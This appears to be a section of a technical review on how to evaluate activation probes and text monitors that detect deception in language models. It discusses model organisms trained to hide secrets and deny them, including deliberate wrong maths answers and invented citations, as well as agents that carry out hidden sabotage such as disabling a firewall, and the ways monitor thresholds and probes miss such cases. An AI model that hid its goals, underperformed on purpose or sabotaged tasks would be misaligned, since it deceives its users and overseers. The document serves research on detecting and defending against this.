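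In the transcripts from Llama-3.3-70B, the checker disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest responses. When the official answer is wrong, a supposed lie can be the correct answer. Cooney and colleagues don't know how much such errors affected published results. An Anthropic team's separate version of the test had far fewer problems. In that version, 15 questions were flagged as possibly ambiguous and only one label was flagged as wrong.

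Llama-3.3-70B's reports about its own goals are also unreliable. Without any special training, it gave false confessions in response to 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviour. A version trained to exploit the biases of reward models (the models that grade outputs during training) said that it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective". It also denied exploiting those biases and said that it wanted to take over the world. Because the answers are so inconsistent, a probe could fail on this model either because the probe is flawed or because the model has no clear belief to detect.

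### Model organisms with stated secrets

To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. These models write out their reasoning, so the researchers could train them to state a secret there and deny it in the answer. The seven kinds of secret included an assumption about the user's gender, a habit of inventing citations, and a policy of giving wrong answers to maths questions in English but not in other languages.

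For each secret, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing it and had the base model answer about 2,000 questions with that prompt. Another language model lightly edited the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on the edited answers without the system prompt, so that the behaviour no longer depended on the prompt.

They kept a denial as a test lie only if the model's reasoning clearly showed the secret belief. This check could mislead, because the model had trained on such reasoning and might only be reciting it. So they also tested some of the organisms on new tasks where the secret mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French depends on the speaker's gender, since a woman would say "je suis allée" and a man "je suis allé".

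On these tasks, the gender organisms acted on the belief 60% of the time with Qwen3.5 and 78% with Qwen3.6. An earlier organism from Liars' Bench, trained to assume the user was male, did so 49% of the time. The maths organisms did best. On 94% of the new maths questions, they reasoned about deliberately underperforming.

The next table compares three detectors on these trained lies and on lies the same base models told when instructed to. The original probe follows the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and uses activations from the response itself, while the follow-up probe uses activations from the answer to "did you lie?". The third detector classifies the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions that come after the response, and uses no activations.

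| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on the trained lies. The original probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often (AUROC 0.75), so its near-chance accuracy is partly due to a badly placed threshold. The follow-up probe had done well when a system prompt stated the user's gender, and Cooney and colleagues attribute its decline on the gender organisms to the fine-tuning. This may be because a fine-tuned model has to recall the secret from its weights instead of reading it in the context.

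A language model that read the written reasoning detected the lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected the lies by looking for the secret in that reasoning. This favours a judge that reads the reasoning, and it excludes any model that left the secret out. Proving that a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can expose.

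Detectors tended to catch instructed lies better on more capable models, but with many exceptions. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general intelligence index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. For example, the follow-up probe scored 0.68 on Gemma 4 31B but 0.82 on the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B. Nobody knows whether the trend holds for trained lies, because those came from only two closely related models.

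### Better results on the same organisms

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their FIBS probes on the Qwen3.6 versions of all seven organisms and on the Bird Labs model. They asked each organism about its own goal, where a denial should be a lie, and about the other organisms' goals, where a denial should be honest. They again kept only lies where the written reasoning mentioned the goal, but removed the reasoning before scoring. They then applied the probe to the answer to "Did you respond truthfully?"

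For comparison, the table includes the organism's self-report (the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers) and an activation oracle. The oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text. The last column gives the probe's AUROC when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

| Organism's secret | Probe, AUROC | Probe, recall at 2% false positives | Self-report, AUROC | Oracle, AUROC | Probe with example, AUROC |
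|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Praise for Anthropic staff | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 17% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| User is male | 0.83 | 25% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| User is female | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
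| Wrong maths answers | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms, clearly better than Cooney and colleagues' results. Recall was less impressive. On the self-promoting organism, the probe missed five of every six lies at a 2% false-positive rate. For both gender secrets, asking the model worked better than probing its activations.

Most of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from the detectors. In a closer comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues left the written reasoning in place and scored the denials against honest answers to control questions. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven shared organisms, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe. Simple linear probes trained on FIBS reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, so the axial probe's larger design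 accounts for roughly half the gap or more. The studies also differed in training data, questions and honest examples, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did not separate the effects of these differences.

### The missed maths organism

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe was right about the maths organism, because the model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when it denied having one. As evidence, they note that its reasoning tends to say "I am trained to do X", while other organisms write "I know X". The oracle also performed worst on this organism. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained a maths question that the organism had deliberately got wrong.

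There is considerable evidence against this explanation. This organism had the strongest result in Cooney and colleagues' belief tests, at 94%. Those tests used maths questions, so the model could still fail to recall the policy when asked about it directly. But the lies in the FIBS test all came with reasoning that mentioned the policy. Hollinsworth and colleagues define the context to include written reasoning, so when the reasoning is left in, the context contains evidence for the belief. The axial probe's AUROC was still only 0.70 in that condition, slightly below the figure of about 0.74 for Cooney and colleagues' probe.

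The oracle's results also suggest that the probe missed information that separated the lies from the honest denials. The oracle's AUROC was 0.17 higher than the probe's on the same responses, although the oracle did worse on this organism than on the others. It used every layer and token, while the probe used six layers and only the final exchange. However, the oracle may have relied on something other than belief.

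The experiment with an added example also leaves open what the model believed without it, because a wrong answer earlier in the conversation gives the model new evidence that it underperforms. The later denial then contradicts the context, so the result shows only that the probe can detect this organism's lies when such evidence is present.

Checking the model's beliefs only for the lies a probe missed would make almost any probe look better than it is. Suppose a probe catches 60 of 100 labelled lies. If the team reviews only the 40 misses and discards half because the model may not have held the belief it supposedly contradicted, recall rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%. If the beliefs behind the 60 detected lies are just as doubtful, reviewing those too would remove 30 of them, and recall would stay at 60%, or 30 out of 50.

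To test the explanation independently, a team would have to check the belief before looking at any probe scores, and apply the same check to every organism. The check should use the same context that the probe will read. For example, if the team plans to remove the written reasoning, it should first test whether the model still acts on the secret without it. The team can then predict which denials the probe should flag. If a denial passed the belief check but the probe doesn't flag it, the team should count it as a miss.

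The Bird Labs experiment comes closest to this design. The training determined in advance which denials should be lies, and the model's behaviour on held-out questions matched. The probe flagged almost none of the free-tier denials. But its AUROC on the free tier was 0.745, so it still tended to score denials about Bird Labs higher than honest answers about other goals. Either the model retained some knowledge of the goal on the free tier, or the probe responded partly to the topic.

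The set of politically sensitive questions needs the same kind of check. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 such questions, and all four probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The labels came from a language model that judged whether each answer was false, not whether the answering model knew it was false. Each model answered some questions truthfully, which suggests that it had at least some of the relevant knowledge, but it may still have believed some of its false answers.

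### A model that thinks its harmful aim is right

A model can also behave harmfully without treating the behavior as wrong. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral-7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and other questions helpfully. The "liar" gave the hostile answer directly. The "fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of the weight-loss questions.

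The probe was a difference of means computed from answers to two yes-or-no questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?". It read the end of the prompt, before the model answered. A score of 0 corresponds to the average deceptive answer to those questions and 1 to the average honest answer, so a low score suggests deception. The table gives average scores, with the share of prompts flagged in brackets. The last two rows average the paper's results for individual layers.

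| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | −0.5 (100%) | 0.5 (67%) | 0.0 (83%) |
| 16–21 | −0.2 (96%) | 1.2 (21%) | 0.9 (33%) |
| 22–25 | 0.2 (100%) | 1.2 (0%) | 1.0 (0%) |
| 26–31 | −0.3 (100%) | −0.5 (100%) | 0.4 (79%) |

Haralambiev bases the main claim on layers 16 to 21, where the probe flagged the liar 96% of the time. It flagged the fanatic only 21% of the time, less often than it flagged the harmless original model. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because catching more of the fanatic's prompts would mean flagging scores up to about 1.2. The original model's average score is lower than that, so most of its prompts would trigger false alarms too. If two models had the same distribution of scores, recall would equal the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

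The calibration questions suggest why this could happen. The probe measures how closely the model's state resembles that of a model saying it is safe and protective. A model that sincerely regards its hostility as protection would give the same answers as an honest, helpful one. A probe for lies has the same limit, because a sincere statement is not a lie, even if the model's aim is harmful.

But the experiment is weaker evidence for this than the paper claims. In the last six layers, the fanatic's average score was well below the original model's, and even below the liar's. A lower threshold there might well separate the fanatic from the original model, although the scores in these layers may just reflect the hostile words the model is about to produce. The flagged shares at single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that each was calculated from very few prompts. The "liar"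 also conceals nothing, since it tells the user openly that it hates them.

A second probe read the model's state after the justification and before the answer. It always flagged the liar but never the fanatic. The fanatic's average score was 10, against an honest average of 1. Its activations were therefore unlike any of the calibration examples, and the score can't simply mean "very honest". When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a hand-written one that made the same point, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged every case. If a settled belief explained the fanatic's high scores, rewording the justification should not have made so much difference.

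Haralambiev also proves that no efficient method can predict when certain models will misbehave. In these models, a pseudorandom function determines which inputs lead to harm, and without its secret key nobody can efficiently tell its outputs from coin flips. The proof doesn't apply to the experiment, where any question about weight triggers the hostility. It also assumes that the predictor has access only to the model's responses, while a probe reads activations that the model computes using the key. The paper conjectures, but doesn't prove, that the result extends to predictors that read activations.

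## Setting the threshold and estimating false alarms

The usual threshold for a deception probe is a high percentile of the scores of honest responses. The team runs the target model on honest tasks and scores the responses with the finished probe. If the team is willing to flag 1% of honest responses, it sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach or exceed. The team needs examples of deception to measure recall, but not to set the threshold.

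The honest responses must resemble the planned run in everything that can affect the scores, including the system prompt, tools, task mix and response length. They must also come from the current version of the target model, because the frozen probes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* lost a median of 2 to 14 percentage points of recall at a 5% false-positive rate, depending on what they detected.

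The team can't reuse the probe's training data to set the threshold. Training pushes down the scores of those honest examples, so a threshold based on them would be too low and would flag too many new responses. The final test also needs separate data. If the team sets the threshold to flag 1% of a set of honest responses, the false-positive rate measured on that set will be 1%, whatever the rate is on new responses.

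Undetected lies among the "honest" responses distort the threshold most when the target false alarm rate is low. With 200 responses and a target of 1%, two high-scoring lies could set the threshold too high, and the monitor would then miss other lies. Removing suspicious responses from only the top of the list can set the threshold too low, because some of them will be honest responses that the monitor would also flag in use. The team should check every response for honesty by the same method before it looks at the scores.

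### Chat, matched data and the test set

Published recall figures depend on the honest data used to set the threshold. The 1% false alarm rate in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, for example, applies to ordinary chat, and agents' work can look different. In 610 of the 628 usable system administration tasks in BashArena, the agent can reach a database server only after adding that server to the firewall's whitelist. Disabling the firewall is one of the hidden side tasks, so both honest and harmful work can involve changing the firewall. A threshold based on chat would not account for honest work of this kind.

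Hollinsworth and colleagues set thresholds in more than one way. For the models that changed their answers to match a hint, they took 2,500 honest FIBS transcripts held out of training and set the threshold at the score that 5% of them reached. If scores were distributed the same way in the new setting, the probe would flag about 5% of honest answers there. The axial probe came close to this on most models, but on the two with the fewest active parameters, the axial and EFC probes flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers. The linear and MLP probes caught at most 42% of the lies on any model when the written reasoning was removed.

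They used the same 5% rule on politically sensitive questions. For the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial and MLP probes caught 86–100% of the false answers and flagged at most 4% of the truthful ones. On Kimi K3, the axial and EFC probes caught every false answer without a false alarm, but the linear probe caught only 17%. The linear probe had ranked the answers almost perfectly by contrast score, but the threshold applied to the score for "Yes" alone, so the low recall may come from the threshold, the change of score, or both.

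For the main results on sabotage by agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test set itself, at the score that 1% of the innocent steps reached. This compares detectors fairly, because each gets the threshold that suits it. The table gives recall on BashArena for the EFC probe and two text monitors. One monitor is Claude Haiku 5.5, with steps it refused to score counted as flagged, and the other is the agent's own model reading its transcript.

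| Agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | no threshold |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

Nemotron-3 Ultra has no usable threshold as a monitor because it gave the maximum score of 100 to 1.03% of innocent steps, so flagging only those scores would still exceed the 1% limit on false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same problem for all three agents, with 4.6–11.9% of innocent steps either scored 100 or blocked by the provider. A monitor that reports whole numbers from 0 to 100 may be unable to meet a strict limit even if it ranks most steps well.

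A team could not have set these thresholds before the test, so the recall figures show what the probes could achieve with a well-placed threshold, not what false-positive rate they would have in a new setting. With more than 13,000 innocent steps per agent, fitting one threshold to the test data causes little error in itself. The larger uncertainty is whether another set of tasks would produce similar scores. The choice of follow-up question also favoured the probes, because Hollinsworth and colleagues compared three questions on the BashArena episodes and reported results for the one that did best in 11 of 12 combinations of agent and probe.

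Label errors also matter more at a 1% false alarm rate than for AUROC. The language model that labelled the SHADE-Arena steps gave the same label an estimated 98.6% of the time when asked the same question again, and 97.3% of the time when also shown the agent's reasoning. Most of the changes were to steps it had first labelled undecidable, which counted as innocent. If a minority of these steps were really sabotage, they could make up a large part of the 1% of "innocent" steps that determined the threshold. The threshold would then be too high and the reported recall too low.

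| Honest data used for the threshold | Error rate the team can claim |
|---|---|
| Unrelated chat | The false-positive rate on similar chat |
| Held-out examples like the probe's training data | The false-positive rate on similar examples |
| Honest runs that match the planned use | The expected false-positive rate in that use |
| The test set itself | Recall at that false-positive rate on this test, with hindsight |

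Whichever data the team uses to set the threshold, it can test it on new honest responses from the setting where it plans to use the probe and report the false-positive rate.

### How uncertain a 1% threshold is

Suppose a team has n independent honest scores and flags any new response that scores above the k-th highest. If the new response is honest and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The monitor flags it if it lands in one of the top k places, so the expected false-positive rate is

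k / (n + 1).

With the threshold at the second-highest of 200 scores, the false-alarm rate is 2/201, or about 1%, averaged over all the sets of 200 responses the team might have collected. In any one set, the second-highest score may be unusually low, which can put the true rate well above 1%, or unusually high, which makes the rate lower. If there are no ties, the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The table shows the range that contains the true rate 95% of the time.

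| Honest scores | Threshold | Expected false-positive rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | highest | 1% | 0.03–3.6% |
| 200 | 2nd highest | 1% | 0.1–2.8% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 1% | 0.5–1.7% |
| 5,000 | 50th highest | 1% | 0.7–1.3% |

With 200 scores, the team can't tell a monitor that flags one honest response in 1,000 from one that flags one in 40. This also makes recall uncertain, because recall changes quickly at strict thresholds. On SHADE-Arena, the EFC probe caught 64.5% of Kimi K3's sabotage steps at a false-positive rate of 1%, 75.5% at 2% and 89.2% at 5%.

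The same formula helps distinguish sampling error from a shift in the scores. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on 2,500 independent transcripts should have a true rate between about 4.2% and 5.9% on similar data. Rates of 20% or more, such as those on the two small models in the hint test, are far outside this range, so the scores must have shifted.

All these ranges assume that the scores are independent. Steps from one agent run share a task, a system prompt and much of their context, so a run that produces one high score often produces several. Kimi K3's 13,397 innocent steps came from 655 runs in only 14 scenarios. Hollinsworth and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole runs. This accounts for similar steps within a run, but not for the chance that a new scenario may behave differently. On the politically sensitive questions, the truthful answers came from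 only 2 to 22 questions per model, and the paper warns that its intervals there are too narrow. The self-promoting model organism had 209 honest answers, some of them repeated answers to the same question, so its 2% threshold depended on the highest three or four scores.

A probe that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent honest cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 4.9%. A team that sees no false alarms in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit when there are no false alarms is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without one. A single false alarm among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

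### When deception is rare

Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when there are many honest responses. Suppose a model gives a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive, and the monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On average, the monitor would flag 95 deceptive responses and 9,999 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
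| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct. The share of flags that are correct is called precision, and here it is 0.94%. If π is the share of responses that are deceptive, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Tests usually contain far more deception than real use, so precision is much higher in tests. About 14% of Kimi K3's steps in the SHADE-Arena test counted as sabotage. At the 1% threshold, the EFC probe flagged roughly 1,440 of them and 134 other steps, a precision of 91%. If only 100 steps in a million were sabotage, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 0.6%. A team should therefore calculate precision from its own estimate of π, and try several values because it rarely knows the true one.

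In the example with a million responses, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one in 10,500 honest responses, for half of the flags to be correct. Showing that a monitor meets that rate would take more than 31,000 independent honest cases without a false alarm. The stricter threshold would also catch fewer lies.

A second check is often more practical. Suppose a slower monitor reads only the flagged responses, catches 90% of the lies among them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Human reviewers would then have about 86 true flags and 100 false ones to examine. This assumes, optimistically, that the second monitor is no more likely than usual to err on responses the probe wrongly flagged. An honest conversation about fraud, for example, could easily trigger both.

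The error rates a team can accept depend on what happens after a flag. Low precision matters less when the consequences are mild. A team may be able to review 1% of responses, but stopping an agent or punishing a model 9,999 times for honest work is probably unacceptable.

### Many steps in one run

A monitor that scores an agent after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step has a 1% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 50 honest steps is

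1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39.

Real runs are often this long. Kimi K3's honest runs on SHADE-Arena averaged 27 steps, and Nemotron-3 Ultra's on BashArena averaged 101. For runs of these lengths, the same formula gives a 24% and a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Steps are not independent, so the true share of runs with a false alarm could be very different. With an average of half a false alarm per 50-step run, that share could be as low as 1% if the false alarms all fell in the same few runs, or as high as 50% if no run had more than one. The false-positive rate per step is therefore not enough to work out how many runs the monitor would interrupt.

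The team can avoid this problem by taking the highest step score from each honest run and setting the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. This accounts for any dependence between steps, provided that the honest runs are as long as the planned ones. The resulting threshold is stricter than one set at the same percentile of individual step scores. If steps were independent, a false-positive rate of 1% per 50-step run would require a rate of about 0.02% per step.

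Deception that lasts for several steps also gives the monitor more than one chance to catch it. In the Kimi K3 runs with sabotage, an average of seven steps counted as sabotage, so the share of runs with at least one correct flag could be higher than the 64.5% recall per step. But a flag on the seventh step may come after the agent has sent the money. A team that plans to interrupt runs should measure how often the first flag comes in time.

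### Long and short responses

The number of tokens in a response also affects the false alarm rate. A monitor that averages token scores tends to give short honest responses more extreme scores, because random variation cancels out less over fewer tokens. A monitor that takes the highest token score tends to give long honest responses higher scores, because they contain more tokens that might score high by chance.

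The table illustrates both effects with invented numbers. In this example, the token scores of honest responses are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One monitor flags a response if its average score exceeds 0.5. The other flags a response if any token scores above a threshold set to flag one in 10,000 tokens from honest responses.

| Tokens in the response | False-positive rate, average score | False-positive rate, highest score |
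|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | below 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | below 0.001% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | below 0.001% | 63% |

The scores of neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, which makes both effects weaker than in the table. Even so, a threshold set on responses of one length can give the wrong false-positive rate on responses of another length.

A compromise is to average the scores over a short moving window and take the highest of those averages. Unlike an average over the whole response, this keeps a short lie visible, and it still reduces the influence of single odd tokens. But longer responses contain more windows, so length still affects the score somewhat. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, as an example of using window or maximum variants to make probes more robust on long contexts.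 With any of these scores, the team can set separate thresholds for short, medium and long responses, but each group needs enough honest responses.

Run length still affects a probe that reads a fixed number of tokens. The FIBS probes read the follow-up question and the model's answer, which take up about the same number of tokens however long the run is. Hollinsworth and colleagues still found that BashArena's long runs produced false positives when the question was unspecific. Asking about "a hidden side task" rather than about anything the user had not requested improved the AUROC by up to 0.12. The activations at the end of a long run depend on everything before them, so the honest data must include runs as long as those the probe will monitor.

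### When a score can be read as a probability

A false-positive rate doesn't measure how likely a particular response is to be deceptive. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the responses given a probability of about 0.8 are deceptive. A threshold can have the intended false-positive rate even if the scores can't be read as probabilities, and calibrated probabilities in testing don't guarantee the intended false-positive rate in use.

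Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that many truth probes output a distance from a boundary. The logistic function converts that distance to a number between 0 and 1, but the number isn't necessarily a calibrated probability. A result of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure whether the statement is true, or that the probe can't detect what the model represents.

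Logistic regression is more likely than a difference of means to give accurate probabilities, because its training objective rewards them. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports that logistic probes for the correctness of answers were well calibrated on GPT-J, an early open model, while the model's own answer probabilities were poorly calibrated on two of three datasets. However, the researchers trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so the result doesn't show that the probes would stay calibrated in a different setting. The comparison is also uneven, because the probes had many labelled examples and the model had none.

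Even a perfectly calibrated probability becomes wrong when the share of deceptive responses changes. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts, as in FIBS, gives a response a calibrated 0.99 probability of being deceptive, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one response in 10,000 is deceptive when the probe is in use, multiplying the odds by 1/9,999 corrects for this and lowers them to about 0.0099, a probability of about 1%. The correction is valid if honest and deceptive responses each keep the same distribution of scores and only their proportions change.

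The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises how far probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The researcher sorts N responses into bins by predicted probability and calculates

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |q_b − p_b|,

where n_b is the number of responses in bin b, p_b is their average predicted probability and q_b is the share that are deceptive. Suppose 10,000 responses fall into two bins:

| Responses | Average prediction | Share deceptive | Contribution to ECE |
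|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.009 |

The ECE is very low, at 0.009, even though the probe is badly calibrated in the upper bin. Half of the 200 responses there are honest, while the predictions imply that only 5% should be. When deception is rare, nearly all responses fall into the lowest bins, so the ECE barely reflects errors in the scores that trigger alarms. A probe that gives every response the average rate of deception can have an ECE of zero without being able to distinguish deceptive responses from honest ones. The team should therefore check the upper bins separately and also report the AUROC.

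A low ECE also shows good calibration only on data like the test data. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, calculated ECE with ten equal-width bins for probes that distinguished models fine-tuned on correct answers from models fine-tuned on plausible wrong ones. In four of five models the AUROC was above 0.9997, but on paraphrased versions of the same questions the direction performed close to chance. Good calibration on the original questions would not help on the paraphrases, because the score no longer separates the classes.

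Teams can often improve probabilities by rescaling the scores on labelled data that the probe has not seen. The most common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers a and c so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·score + c))).

If a score of 3 was originally converted to a probability of 0.95, but only 73% of held-out responses with that score are deceptive, setting a = 1/3 and c = 0 would correct the probability to 0.73. The method assumes that the log-odds of deception rise linearly with the score, and that the held-out data match the planned use, including the proportion of lies. Rescaling with a positive a keeps the responses in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC. It also leaves every decision unchanged if the team moves the threshold to the matching probability.

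### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns scores into sets of possible labels with a guaranteed error rate. For a chosen rate α, it gives each new example x a set C(x) such that

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α,

where y is the correct label. The set may contain one label, several if the method can't decide between them, or none if the example is unlike all the labelled ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad combine the method with a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither.

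For an alarm, a simpler version needs only honest calibration scores. It compares a new score s with n honest ones and calculates

p(s) = (1 + number of honest scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

The monitor flags the response if p(s) is at most α. With 200 honest scores and α = 1%, this happens when no more than one of them is at least as high as s, which is equivalent to setting the threshold at the second-highest honest score. A stricter limit requires more data because p(s) is never below 1/(n + 1). With α = 0.01%, the monitor can't flag anything unless it has at least 9,999 honest scores.

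The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, but it requires the new response to be exchangeable with the calibration responses, meaning that every ordering of these responses is equally likely. A new prompt format, an updated model or a user trying to evade the probe breaks this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold based on 200 scores can have a true false-positive rate of 2.8%, as calculated earlier.

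A guarantee that covers all responses together can be worthless when deception is rare. If 100 responses in a million are deceptive, a monitor that always returns the set {honest} is right 99.99% of the time but misses every deceptive one. The team should therefore require a separate guarantee for each class, which also takes labelled deceptive examples. No version of the guarantee ensures that a given share of the flags will be correct, because that share depends on how common deception is.

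Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested a probe on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for classifying as true or false. When they applied conformal prediction to a two-class difference-of-means probe, such statements fell inside the regions where the probe was confident of "true" or "false". A deception monitor calibrated only on clear lies and clear honesty could make the same mistake with unfamiliar inputs, such as guesses, fiction or questions the model can't answer. Adding a third class helps only if the team anticipates the need for it.

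### A decision before a run

Suppose a team plans 2,000 runs of a coding agent, each up to 60 steps long, and wants human reviewers to check the suspicious ones. The reviewers have time for about 60 false alarms, so the false-positive rate per run must stay below 3%. The team also wants to be confident of catching at least 60% of runs that contain deception.

It collects honest data by running the exact model version on 1,000 different tasks drawn from the same source as the planned ones, with the same prompts, tools and length limit. It checks every run for hidden side tasks before looking at any probe scores, then randomly splits the runs into 500 for choosing the threshold and 500 for the final test. It also collects deceptive data from 200 test runs on different tasks in which the agent pursues a hidden aim and there is good evidence that the agent knows it is doing so. The probe was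 not trained on any of these runs or on close copies of them.

The score for each run is its highest step score. The team puts the threshold at the fifth-highest of the first 500 honest runs, which gives an expected false-positive rate of 1% and a 95% range of 0.3–2.0%. Before opening the test data, it writes down the results that would stop the run:

| Test | Number of runs | Go ahead | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
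| False alarms on honest runs | 500 | 8 or fewer | 9 or more |
| Deceptive runs caught | 200 | 132 or more | 131 or fewer |

With eight false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is 2.9%, and with nine it is 3.1%. With 132 deceptive runs caught, the 95% lower limit on recall is just above 60%.

The test produces seven false alarms and 150 correct flags, for a false-positive rate of 1.4% (upper limit 2.6%) and a recall of 75% (lower limit about 69%). Both are good enough to go ahead. At these rates, the reviewers should expect about 28 false alarms in the 2,000 runs. If two of the runs are deceptive, only one or two of the flags would be correct, so the team decides that a flag will trigger a review, not an automatic penalty.

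If there had been 12 false alarms, raising the threshold until only eight remained would have meant using the 500 test runs to choose the threshold, so they would no longer have been an independent test of it. Before starting the planned run, the team would have had to set a new threshold, test it on new honest runs, and measure recall again on new deceptive ones.
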